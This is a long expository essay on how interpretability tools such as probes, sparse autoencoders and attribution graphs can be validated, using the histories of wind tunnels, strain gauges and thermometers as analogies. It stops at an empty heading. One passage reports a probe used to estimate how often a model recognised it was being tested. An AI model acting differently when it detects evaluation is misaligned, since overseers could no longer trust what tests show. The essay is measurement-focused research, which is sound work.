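# Interpretability Tools as Scientific Instruments and Their Validation

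## What do interpretability tools measure?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns, and nobody writes down the steps by which a language model (a network trained to predict text) arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those steps from the network's internal numbers.

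Much of this work relies on probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. Each turns a neural network's internal numbers into a reading, much as a strain gauge turns the stretching of a beam into an electrical signal. What the reading measures is less obvious for these tools than for the gauge, and it differs from tool to tool.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. Both add their output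 to a running total, so the activation at any depth is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the model.

Early researchers tried to interpret networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is roughly a single entry in such a list. This mostly failed for language models because the typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now look for features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Most tools assume the simplest such structure, a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the entries. A feature is more strongly present when an activation contains more of its pattern, and a whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of patterns.

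A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a network could hold more features than that if their directions overlapped. Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where they gave tiny networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were rare enough, the networks stored more than two.

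*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is on; if h is −1, only the second is. If h is 0, the features are either both off or both on, and a readout that assumes they are off will sometimes be wrong. Suppose each feature is on 1 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both are then on in about one of every 10,000 inputs, and a readout that clips negative values to zero recovers about 99 percent of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Overlap therefore loses little information when features seldom occur together, but the amount recovered depends on the readout, so a poor linear reading does not show that a feature is missing.

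Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence for it, because two features with perpendicular directions also produce such neurons when those directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Researchers also dispute whether networks contain a definite set of features, though most of the tools below are built on the assumption that they do.

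### Probes

A probe is for a question that the researcher already has. Say the question is whether a text is about cats. The researcher collects texts labelled "cat" and "not cat", records the activation that each produces at some layer, and fits a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier is linear, it computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·x, one multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A score above a chosen threshold counts as "cat".

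The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons whose average activation on cat-related text is (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose w is that average, b is −0.5 and the threshold is 0. A new text with activation (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 − 0.5 = 0.36, so the reading is "cat". Another text with activation (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.08 + 0 + 0.07 − 0.5 = −0.35, so the reading is "not cat".

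A probe's score applies to a single input. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) distinguishes this score from the probe's accuracy, which is measured over a whole test set. A probe that is right 98 percent of the time can still be wrong about a particular text.

People usually infer from a probe's high accuracy that the network represents the property. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) urge caution in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, because a probe detects a correlation. If most of the cat texts are about pets, w may well be a direction for pets rather than cats. The method also finds only properties that somebody thought to label. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

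### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on a large stock of activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

One entry of the dictionary is a latent. Its direction is d_j, and z_j is how strongly it fires on this input. The dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, since superposition would call for that, but on any one input nearly all the z_j are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

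loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a charge on firing, and the number λ sets the price. (Designers usually fix the length of every d_j at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the z_j, stretch the d_j to make up for it, and escape the charge without making anything sparser.)

In a small example, the activation is x = (1.5, 2.0) and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). In a JumpReLU SAE, a common design, a latent fires only when its match with the input exceeds a learned threshold. Here the match is the dot product of x with the latent's direction, and the threshold is 2.2 for all three latents. The matches are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, so only the third latent fires, at 2.5. The rebuilt activation is 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.0), which equals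 x exactly.

The two-latent description, 1.5 d₁ + 2.0 d₂, also has zero reconstruction error, so only the penalty on latent activation separates it from the one-latent description. At λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 for the one-latent version and 0.35 for the two-latent version, which favors the single latent. The reading would still be a single latent with zero error even if the network had stored two separate features that happened to occur together on this input.

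Latents also come without names, so a researcher or a language model names each one by looking through the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this method often produces a plausible description even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. The conclusion that a network has a feature for a given concept therefore depends on both the decomposition and the naming, and either can fail.

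SAEs can lose much of the information in the activations they are meant to reproduce. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when OpenAI's researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The number of latents is also not a count of anything in the network, because the SAE's designers choose it. Shi and colleagues cite the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, who note that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

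### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activation at one point in a network, but not how the network gets from that point to the next. Much of the difficulty in describing that step lies in the MLPs, whose output is not a simple weighted sum of their input. A transcoder is a sparse network trained much like an SAE, except that it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct influence of one latent on a later one can be calculated with only multiplication and addition, as long as the flow of information between tokens is held fixed.

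In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) based their method on a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the activation at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs at once gives a replacement model. On an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original for 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

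A stand-in that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so researchers correct it for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns (which token draws on which) and some scaling factors at the values the original model produced, and at every layer and token they add an error term equal to what the transcoder missed. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches the original exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

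The attribution graph is a drawing of this local model. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible output tokens. An edge has the weight

edge = (activation of the source) × (strength of the link)

so a latent that fires at 2.0 and connects to a later one with strength 0.3 contributes 0.6 to it. The contributions arriving at a latent add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and a pruning step typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while giving up about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

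In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through latents that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and meet at latents that promote "DAG". "National" plays little part in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention, which the method holds fixed and so cannot explain.

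People want to infer that the original network produced its answer along these paths. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation the model performs. Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by perturbing features in the original network and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph implied. The changes generally matched the graph qualitatively, with some deviations.

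### The vocabulary of measurement

Engineers distinguish the reading, which is a tool's output, from the measurand, which is the quantity someone wants to know, and inferences from one to the other can go wrong. For the cat probe, the reading is 0.36, and the measurand is whether the network represents the text as being about cats. Calibration establishes how readings relate to known values of the measurand, with what error and under what conditions. For a probe, that means running it on new texts of known content, counting the correct and incorrect classifications at each score, and recording what kinds of text were tested.

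Repeatability is the agreement between readings repeated under the same conditions. Researchers can test this by training the same SAE twice from different random starting points and checking whether the dictionaries match. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) connects repeatability to safety audits, where relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence.

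A tool can be perfectly repeatable and still lack validity, which means responding to the measurand itself rather than to something correlated with it. Shi and colleagues review an example from Karvonen and colleagues, who worked with networks trained on transcripts of chess games. A probe for whether a player may still castle scored 0.89 out of 1 on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess. The probe could score this well because castling rights correlate with the number of moves played and the form of the transcript.

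A null control is a test on a case where there is nothing to find. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a tool that failed such a test. The tool measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a given direction lies within a small set of directions for moral content, just before the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct begins its answer. For random directions matched to the network's own statistics, 95 percent of the readings fell below 0.557. Directions already known to concern moral content should have scored higher, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, well inside the random range. Reblitz-Richardson observes that an instrument broken in this way returns a plausible number and no error message. A researcher who got a low number for the model's "refuse this request" direction there might therefore have concluded that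 refusal has nothing to do with morality, even though the tool could not have detected a connection at that point in the network if one existed.

### Decodable, used, predictive

A sound reading may still not support the conclusion that somebody wants to draw from it. Three claims each need their own evidence: that a property can be decoded from the activations, that the network uses the property, and, stronger still, that changing the property would change behaviour as predicted.

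A probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen is enough to show that information can be decoded from a model's activations. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as the common method of activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Paris to Rome, it depends on something in that activation. A related test, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe has found and looks for a change in behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises that work as showing that a probe's performance need not track how much the information matters to the task.

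Probe accuracy does not reliably show whether a model uses the information being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations corresponding to the objects, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count.

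Interventions can also mislead. When a researcher disables one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the part was idle. A large effect shows that the part matters but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on songbirds. Briefly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song returns. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so the first experiment alone would have led researchers to overestimate the region's role in song.

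Prediction requires the researcher to state beforehand what a component does, which quantities should change when the component changes and in which direction, and which should stay the same. Barez and colleagues set three such tests for an SAE latent: removing it should remove the corresponding concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and its effects should be confined to that concept. Prediction is the hardest standard to meet, and the tools have a mixed record on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), which rates four families of methods against scientific standards, gives both SAEs and probes only a "maybe" for predictability.

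How much calibration matters depends on what a tool is for. An attribution graph used as an illustration can be valuable without calibration, because it suggests an idea that researchers can test, and showing the clearest example does no harm. But a tool used as an instrument has to work on cases its user did not pick, with a known error rate. Barez and colleagues complain that published work often shows selected examples and leaves out failures, which rewards explanations for being persuasive. Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

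The difference between a probe's reading and what it is meant to measure matters when a decision depends on that reading. Anthropic has used a probe to estimate how often its model Claude Mythos recognised that it was being tested, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimate was 8 to 17 percent of the time. Suppose the probe flagged 12 percent of tests, a hypothetical figure within that range. If it also flags 12 percent of cases in which the model has not recognised a test, the true share could be zero. If it flags only 1 percent of those cases and catches 60 percent of the real ones, the true share is about 19 percent.

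## How did engineers come to trust wind tunnels and strain gauges?

When aeronautical engineers began designing aircraft from wind tunnel measurements, they did not know how accurate those measurements were. A wind tunnel blows air past a fixed model while a balance measures the force on it. Designers need the force on a full-sized aircraft in open air, and in the early 1910s nobody knew how well the force on the model predicted it. No laboratory had an object of known drag, or air resistance, to check its tunnel against. Engineers had to work out what their tunnels were measuring largely by comparing them with one another, which took about 25 years.

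The bonded strain gauge, invented in the late 1930s, was easier to validate than the wind tunnel because an engineer could bend a metal beam by a known amount and check whether the gauge read the correct strain.

### Two measurements of a sphere

About 1911 Gustave Eiffel, better known for the tower, measured the drag of a sphere in a new tunnel in Paris. Engineers express such results as a drag coefficient,

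C = D / (A × ½ρV²)

where D is the force, A the cross-section of the sphere, ρ the density of the air and V its speed. Dividing by size and speed in this way should let laboratories with different spheres and different fans compare their results. Eiffel's coefficient was 0.18. According to Dryden, in *Reduction of Turbulence in Wind Tunnels*, Föppl of the aerodynamic institute at Göttingen declared a year later that this was obviously wrong, probably a misprint, and that the true value was 0.44. The Göttingen group under Ludwig Prandtl at first supposed that Eiffel had left out a factor of 2, writes the historian Eckert (2017), in *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany*.

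Eiffel repeated the tests with several spheres and speeds, and found that the drag coefficient dropped suddenly at a critical air speed. The Göttingen tunnel had never run that fast. When Prandtl's group fitted a nozzle to speed up the air, they saw the drop too. Both laboratories had measured correctly, but on opposite sides of the critical speed, so averaging their two numbers would have given the wrong coefficient for both flows.

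Prandtl's explanation relied on the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to a surface where friction matters. Behind the widest part of the sphere, pressure rises in the direction of flow and stops the air in the boundary layer, which friction has already slowed. The flow then separates from the surface and leaves a wide wake, which causes most of the drag. In a turbulent boundary layer, eddies mix in faster air from outside, so the flow stays attached to the sphere for longer. This narrows the wake and reduces the drag. In 1914 Prandtl put a thin wire around a sphere to make the boundary layer turbulent, and used smoke to show the narrower wake.

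Speed was only part of the story, though. Prandtl's colleague Wieselsberger could reproduce Eiffel's low values at Göttingen by stretching an open-mesh screen across the air upstream of the sphere, so the state of the incoming air mattered as well. To separate the two effects, engineers use the Reynolds number,

Re = VD/ν

where D is now the diameter and ν is the air's kinematic viscosity, about 0.000015 square metres per second. The drop in drag came at a Reynolds number of about 200,000 in Eiffel's turbulent stream and about 300,000 in Göttingen's smoother one, according to Bacon and Reid (1924), in *The Resistance of Spheres in Wind Tunnels and in Air*. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, those figures correspond to 15 and 22.5 metres per second. At 18 metres per second the same sphere would have had low drag in Paris and high drag in Göttingen, with both balances in perfect order. The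 coefficient that each laboratory had published as a property of the sphere was partly a property of its tunnel.

### The sphere as a test of the tunnel

If turbulence lowers the Reynolds number at which a sphere's drag drops, that number can be used to measure turbulence. Hoerner (1935) recounts in *Tests of Spheres with Reference to Reynolds Number, Turbulence, and Surface Roughness* that Prandtl proposed this use in 1914. The operator raises the air speed, plots the drag coefficient, and notes the Reynolds number at which the coefficient falls below 0.3. A lower number means the tunnel is more turbulent.

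Using the same polished steel sphere, Hoerner reported a critical Reynolds number of 295,000 in a tunnel at Braunschweig and 360,000 in one at the German aviation institute DVL. Tests in flight and under tow gave 395,000 to 405,000 in free air, and squally weather lowered the figure only to 390,000. The free-air results provided a fixed point for comparing tunnels, since they showed how a sphere behaves in the air where aircraft fly.

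Hoerner looked for other things that could change the reading. Roughness on the sphere shifted it by about as much as tunnel turbulence did, which is why the sphere was polished steel. A loud whistling tone lowered the reading from 350,000 to 240,000. A supporting rod at the back of the sphere made almost no difference to it unless the rod was very thick, but the same rod could badly distort a measurement of the low drag beyond the critical point.

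The test is still used in teaching. In *Wind Tunnel Turbulence Study* (2018), a laboratory exercise at North Carolina State University, students use a sphere to find their tunnel's "turbulence factor". This factor is conventionally 385,000 divided by the sphere's critical Reynolds number, so a tunnel where that number is 275,000 has a factor of 1.4. Engineers multiply the Reynolds number of any other test in that tunnel by 1.4 to get an "effective" value, assuming that extra turbulence acts like higher speed or a larger model. Dryden accepted this resemblance in a very general way but called it superficial in detail, so the correction is less well supported than the ranking of tunnels it is based on.

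Engineers met a harder problem when they compared the sphere with a hot-wire anemometer. *Measurements of Intensity and Scale of Wind-Tunnel Turbulence* (Dryden, Schubauer and colleagues, 1936) pointed out that the critical Reynolds number measures what turbulence does to one particular body, not turbulence itself. The anemometer comes closer to measuring turbulence itself. It uses a very fine, electrically heated wire whose temperature, and so its voltage, fluctuates with the speed of the air. Engineers can use the voltage to calculate the intensity of the turbulence, which is the typical size of the speed fluctuations as a fraction of the average speed.

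In early experiments at the US National Bureau of Standards, the two methods agreed well. The agreement became much worse after the staff tried different honeycombs (the grids of cells that straighten the air) and altered the tunnel's entrance. Dryden and colleagues suspected that the size of the eddies mattered as well as their strength. They placed five screens of different mesh in the tunnel, one at a time, and measured the air behind each with two hot wires that they could move apart. Close together, the wires registered the same fluctuations; far apart, they registered unrelated ones. If R(y) is the correlation at separation y, then

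L = ∫ R(y) dy

gives a length that characterises the eddies. With L in hand, the sphere results fell into line. Within experimental error, the critical Reynolds number depended only on

intensity × (D/L)^(1/5)

a combination that the British physicist G. I. Taylor had suggested. By this formula, making the eddies 32 times smaller has the same effect on a sphere as doubling their intensity. Two tunnels with the same hot-wire intensity can therefore give different sphere readings without a fault in either instrument.

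The hot wire also needed a correction. A wire several millimetres long averages over eddies of about that size and so underestimates them. In one case, the correction raised a reading of 0.7 percent by about a fifth. Neither instrument had been a reference standard for the other, but their disagreement was useful because it exposed a variable missing from both measurements.

### Models, scale and flight

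Turbulence also affected tests of airship models. In 1923 Britain's National Physical Laboratory began sending two models to wind tunnels around the world so that every laboratory would measure the same objects. Results from American tunnels differed from the mean by as much as 50 percent, and Dryden reports that later experiments traced the differences to turbulence. Repeating a test in one tunnel could not have revealed these differences. Bacon and Reid thought their own balance was unlikely to be off by more than half a percent, and they noted that tunnels disagreed by much more than experimental error could explain.

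Even a perfectly smooth tunnel leaves the problem of size. In a 1925 lecture, David W. Taylor, in *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests*, set out when a small model can stand in for a large aircraft. Taylor, the secretary of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), listed the quantities that might affect the resistance: size, speed, and the air's density, viscosity and compressibility, as well as gravity. For a model to match an aircraft in every one of these respects in ordinary air, it would have to be the same size and move at the same speed, which defeats the purpose. Engineers therefore have to leave something out. If viscosity is the only complication that matters, the resistance is

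R = ρL²V² × F(VL/ν)

where L is now the length of the object and F is an unknown function that experiments can map. A model and an aircraft with the same Reynolds number then have the same coefficient, whatever F is. Whether it was right to ignore the other quantities is a question that the formula cannot settle. Taylor's answer was to see whether model tests predicted full-scale performance.

Ordinary tunnels could not reach the Reynolds numbers of full-size aircraft. Taylor gave the example of a wing five feet from front to back, which has a Reynolds number of about 4.8 million at 100 miles per hour, while a six-inch model at the same speed reaches only 480,000. A one-twentieth scale model would need 20 times the aircraft's speed, which is faster than sound, and compressibility can't be ignored at that speed. NACA built a tunnel that ran on compressed air. At 20 atmospheres the kinematic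 viscosity falls to a twentieth, so a small model can reach the full-scale Reynolds number at a moderate speed. Tests of three wing sections there showed that scale changed drag more than lift. Taylor concluded that results from ordinary tunnels could not safely be extended to much larger Reynolds numbers.

Agreement between wind tunnel predictions and flight results can be misleading. Some laboratories claimed that their tunnel's turbulence exactly matched the atmosphere's because a few predictions from models had agreed with full-scale results. Dryden called this argument specious, using an airship as an example. In a turbulent tunnel, the model's drag coefficient is high but falls as the Reynolds number rises, so the engineer extrapolates the falling curve and predicts a low value at full size. In a low-turbulence tunnel, the coefficient starts low and changes little, so the engineer also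 predicts a low value. The two predictions can coincide even though the measurements differ widely, so a correct prediction does not show which tunnel, if either, had the right flow.

### Propellers before there was a theory of propellers

Designers went ahead before all this was resolved. William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, when nobody could reliably calculate a propeller's performance. Engineers could treat each slice of the blade as a small wing and add up the forces, but this method needed several corrections, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* describes the state of these corrections as "far from satisfactory".

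Durand and Lesley built propellers in families, changing the blade's twist and other features of its shape step by step, and measured each one over a range of air speeds and rotation speeds. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they tested 125 propellers, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years. To measure the turning force on the shaft, the operator drove the propeller through a spring and found the spring's angle of twist by moving an electrical contact until a telephone receiver clicked.

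The catalogue worked because the results for each blade shape fell roughly on a single curve when plotted against V/(nD), the forward speed divided by the product of rotation rate and diameter. An aircraft flying at 45 metres per second, with a 2.5-metre propeller turning 25 times a second, has a ratio of 0.72. Its designer could look up the efficiency of each shape at 0.72 and choose a propeller to suit the engine, without knowing why one blade was more efficient than another.

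Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, used these propeller tests as a case study in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He calls the method parameter variation and argues that it let engineers get around the lack of a usable theory. They still needed some theory, because applying results from a three-foot model to a real propeller depended on a law of scaling. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* lists the purposes of the first 48 tests, which included checking results against other laboratories and later comparing them with full-sized propellers in free flight.

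In 1924, Durand and Lesley compared wind-tunnel tests of model propellers with flight tests of five propellers on a Vought VE-7 aeroplane. Their paper, *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, reported that efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but that thrust and the power absorbed were both 6 to 10 percent higher. Efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, so if thrust and power are both 8 percent higher at a given speed, the ratio stays the same. A comparison of efficiencies alone would have missed the discrepancy.

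The flight figures were also uncertain. Nobody could measure a propeller's thrust directly in flight, so Lesley's team inferred it from the aeroplane's drag, measured in glides, and its angle of climb or descent. They calibrated the instrument for that angle by tilting it to known positions in a jig, but still allowed for an error of half a degree, which could amount to 17 pounds of thrust and in some cases 4 percent of the total. They also ran the engine on a test stand before and after the flights and found that it had lost about 3½ percent of its power. They assumed the loss was steady and gave each flight its own calibration curve. Because their final curves average many readings, the 6 to 10 percent gap is probably not just scatter, but an error common to all the flights could account for some of it.

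### The bonded strain gauge

Strain is the change in an object's length divided by its original length. It is usually tiny, so engineers measure it in microstrain, or parts per million. A bonded resistance strain gauge is a grid of thin wire or foil on an insulating backing. A technician glues the gauge to the surface of a beam, a wing or a bridge. When the surface stretches, the grid stretches with it and its electrical resistance rises. Edward Simmons at the California Institute of Technology and Arthur Ruge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the gauge independently in 1938.

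One number connects the reading to the strain:

gauge factor = (ΔR/R) / strain

where R is the gauge's resistance and ΔR the change in it. For a gauge of 120 ohms with a factor of 2, a strain of 500 microstrain gives ΔR = 2 × 0.0005 × 120 = 0.12 ohm. To detect so small a change, engineers put the gauge in a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit of four resistors whose output is zero when they balance. With a 5-volt supply, this strain produces about 1.25 millivolts.

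Stretching a wire makes it longer and thinner, which for a typical metal would give a gauge factor of about 1.6. The rest of the factor of 2 comes from a change in how well the strained metal conducts. Makers therefore measure the factor, which requires a strain known from some other source.

A bent beam provides a known strain against which to check a gauge. If a beam of thickness t bends into an arc of radius r, the strain on its outer surface is very nearly t/(2r). A beam 10 millimetres thick, bent to a radius of 10 metres, has a surface strain of 0.01/20, or 500 microstrain. The radius can be calculated from the height of the arc over a given span, here 2 millimetres over 400 millimetres, and an ordinary dial gauge can measure that height. The calculation does not depend on electrical resistance or the stiffness of the metal, so a mistake about the strain gauge cannot affect the value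 used to check it.

A strain gauge is glued to the beam used to calibrate it and breaks when removed, so an engineer cannot calibrate a gauge and then move it to an aircraft. Instead, the maker tests a sample from each production lot and prints the average gauge factor and its tolerance on the packets of the rest. The engineer therefore relies on a gauge that has never been tested against a known strain. This is reasonable if the lot is uniform and the engineer glues the gauge down as well as the maker did, but sampling at the factory can only provide evidence that the lot is uniform.

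Temperature is the main source of error because it changes the resistance of the grid and makes the beam expand. Steel expands by about 12 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so ten degrees of warming stretches an unloaded beam by 120 microstrain, about a quarter of the strain in the example above. The traditional remedy is a dummy gauge, a second gauge of the same type mounted on an unloaded piece of the same steel close by. The technician wires it into the neighbouring arm of the bridge, where equal changes in the two gauges cancel and only the effect of the load remains. This works only while the two pieces of steel are at the same temperature, so the error returns if the sun shines on just one of them.

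Before a test, engineers often run a shunt calibration, in which a known resistor imitates a strain. Connecting a 119,880-ohm resistor in parallel with the 120-ohm gauge lowers the combined resistance to 119.88 ohms. A compression of 500 microstrain would cause the same drop of 0.12 ohm, so the display should show 500 microstrain of compression. If it does not, there is a fault in the wiring, the amplifier or the settings.

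However, the resistor imitates only the gauge's response, not the strain in the metal. If the glue has partly failed and the grid picks up only 60 percent of the strain beneath it, the shunt test still gives 500, but a load that strains the metal by 500 microstrain gives a reading of 300. To check the bond, engineers have to act on the metal or the gauge itself, for instance by hanging a known weight on the structure, or by pressing the gauge with a rubber eraser and watching whether the reading returns to its starting value. The built-in match between a local replacement model and the original network is a check similar to the shunt test. It can reveal a mistake in the arithmetic, but not an attribution graph that misdescribes the network.

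### Five tests for an instrument

The bent beam and the tilting jig each give an instrument a known input, which is the most direct way to test it. The equivalent for a sparse autoencoder is a feature that researchers have planted themselves. As the shunt resistor shows, such a test covers only the part of the measurement chain that the input passes through. It also covers only conditions like those of the test.

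As a null control, Bacon and Reid removed their sphere and measured the force on its supporting rod at every angle they used, so that they could subtract it. They knew this measurement was imperfect, presumably because the sphere changes the flow around the rod, but they calculated that even a 100 percent error in it would barely affect their general conclusions. For a strain gauge, the null control is an unloaded beam, and a reading that drifts without a load will also drift under one.

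Agreement between instruments is most informative when they are unlikely to fail in the same way. Two good balances in the same turbulent tunnel will give the same misleading drag. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, gives an example from his years at a NACA laboratory. In 1946 the engineer Allen Puckett had calculated that a triangular wing at supersonic speed would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. Vincenti's team tested two such wings at about one and a half times the speed of sound, and the one with its thickest part further forward had more drag. They suspected friction, which Puckett's theory ignored, but a balance measures only the total force, so it could not show how much of the drag came from friction.

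So they borrowed a British method and spent about a month adapting it. They coated the wings with a liquid that was mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes, and dusted the surface with talcum powder. A turbulent boundary layer dries the surface faster, so the powder stuck only where the flow had stayed smooth. It stuck to about a quarter of the wing with the forward ridge and three quarters of the other. Turbulent flow causes more surface friction, which accounted for the higher drag. The explanation needed both the balance, to measure the drag, and the powder, to locate the turbulence.

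An instrument also needs a stated range. Dryden's hot wire responded evenly to fluctuations of up to about 100 per second and progressively less to faster ones, and he published the response curve. A later version at the same laboratory was satisfactory up to about 1,000 per second. Without a stated limit, a user would take a weak signal from rapid eddies to mean that there were few of them. Strain gauges also come with stated limits for temperature, maximum strain, and the number of load cycles the grid survives.

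An instrument succeeds in use when designs based on its readings perform as expected, and interpretability tools can be judged by the same standard. One of the wind tunnel's best-known successes is the NACA cowling, a metal cover for air-cooled aircraft engines. Tests in 1928 showed a large reduction in drag, and the cowling did very well in flight on a Curtiss Hawk and a Lockheed Air Express. According to NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, it would not have done nearly as well on a Stinson, which the wider aviation public never understood well.

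## Is there a definite quantity for the tools to measure?

Physicists had defined strain long before anyone built a strain gauge, so the makers of the gauges knew what a correct reading would be. Interpretability researchers have no equally firm definition of a feature. They say that an SAE finds a model's features, but the only lists of features they could check it against come from other SAEs and similar tools, which need the same checking.

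### Temperature and the thermometer

Early thermometer makers faced the same circle, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Nobody can see temperature, so they inferred it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. That takes a rule,

temperature = f(height)

and anyone who wanted to find f by experiment would already have to know the temperature at each height. In practice they marked the column at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal steps, which assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 and disagreed in the middle. When a mercury thermometer stood at 50, according to figures that Chang reproduces from a nineteenth-century source, alcohol showed 44 and water only 26. Nobody could look up the true temperature to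 see which was right.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that a thing can have only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when Regnault filled them with air of different densities. He therefore chose air over mercury, although the agreement did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, because thermometers of the same type can share an error. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule could estimate from experiments how far a real gas thermometer departs from that definition.

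Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For temperature, the first standard was touch, and people trusted early thermometers because they roughly matched what felt hot or cold. People later trusted thermometers over touch, having noticed that the same lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water.

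This history is the best answer to the charge of circularity. People improved the thermometer and the concept of temperature together, so a science can begin without a finished definition of what it measures. One success does not mean that every such effort will converge, however. Interpretability researchers can run a version of Regnault's test by training the same tool twice and comparing the results, but they do not yet have a counterpart to Thomson's theory, which connects temperature to the work an engine can get from heat and so gives the number a meaning outside thermometry.

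In *Calibration: Modelling the Measurement Process* (2017), the philosopher of measurement Eran Tal argues that calibration involves modelling how an instrument produces its readings and testing the model's predictions, not just comparing the instrument with a standard. For example, the official second is defined in terms of an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero, and no atomic clock contains one. Clock builders therefore calculate how much warmth, magnetic fields and other disturbances shift the frequency of their own atoms, correct for each, and check whether the corrected clocks agree.

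Some of this is possible for an SAE. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature of strength 2.5, and the SAE has a latent pointing exactly along it. With the standard penalty, training favours the firing strength z that minimises

(2.5 − z)² + λz

which is z = 2.5 − λ/2. At λ = 0.1 the latent fires at 2.45, and a researcher who knows this can add the missing 0.05 back. But the correction takes for granted that the activation held one feature of strength 2.5, rather than two features that usually occur together, and nobody can settle that by modelling the SAE alone.

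### Surrogate signals

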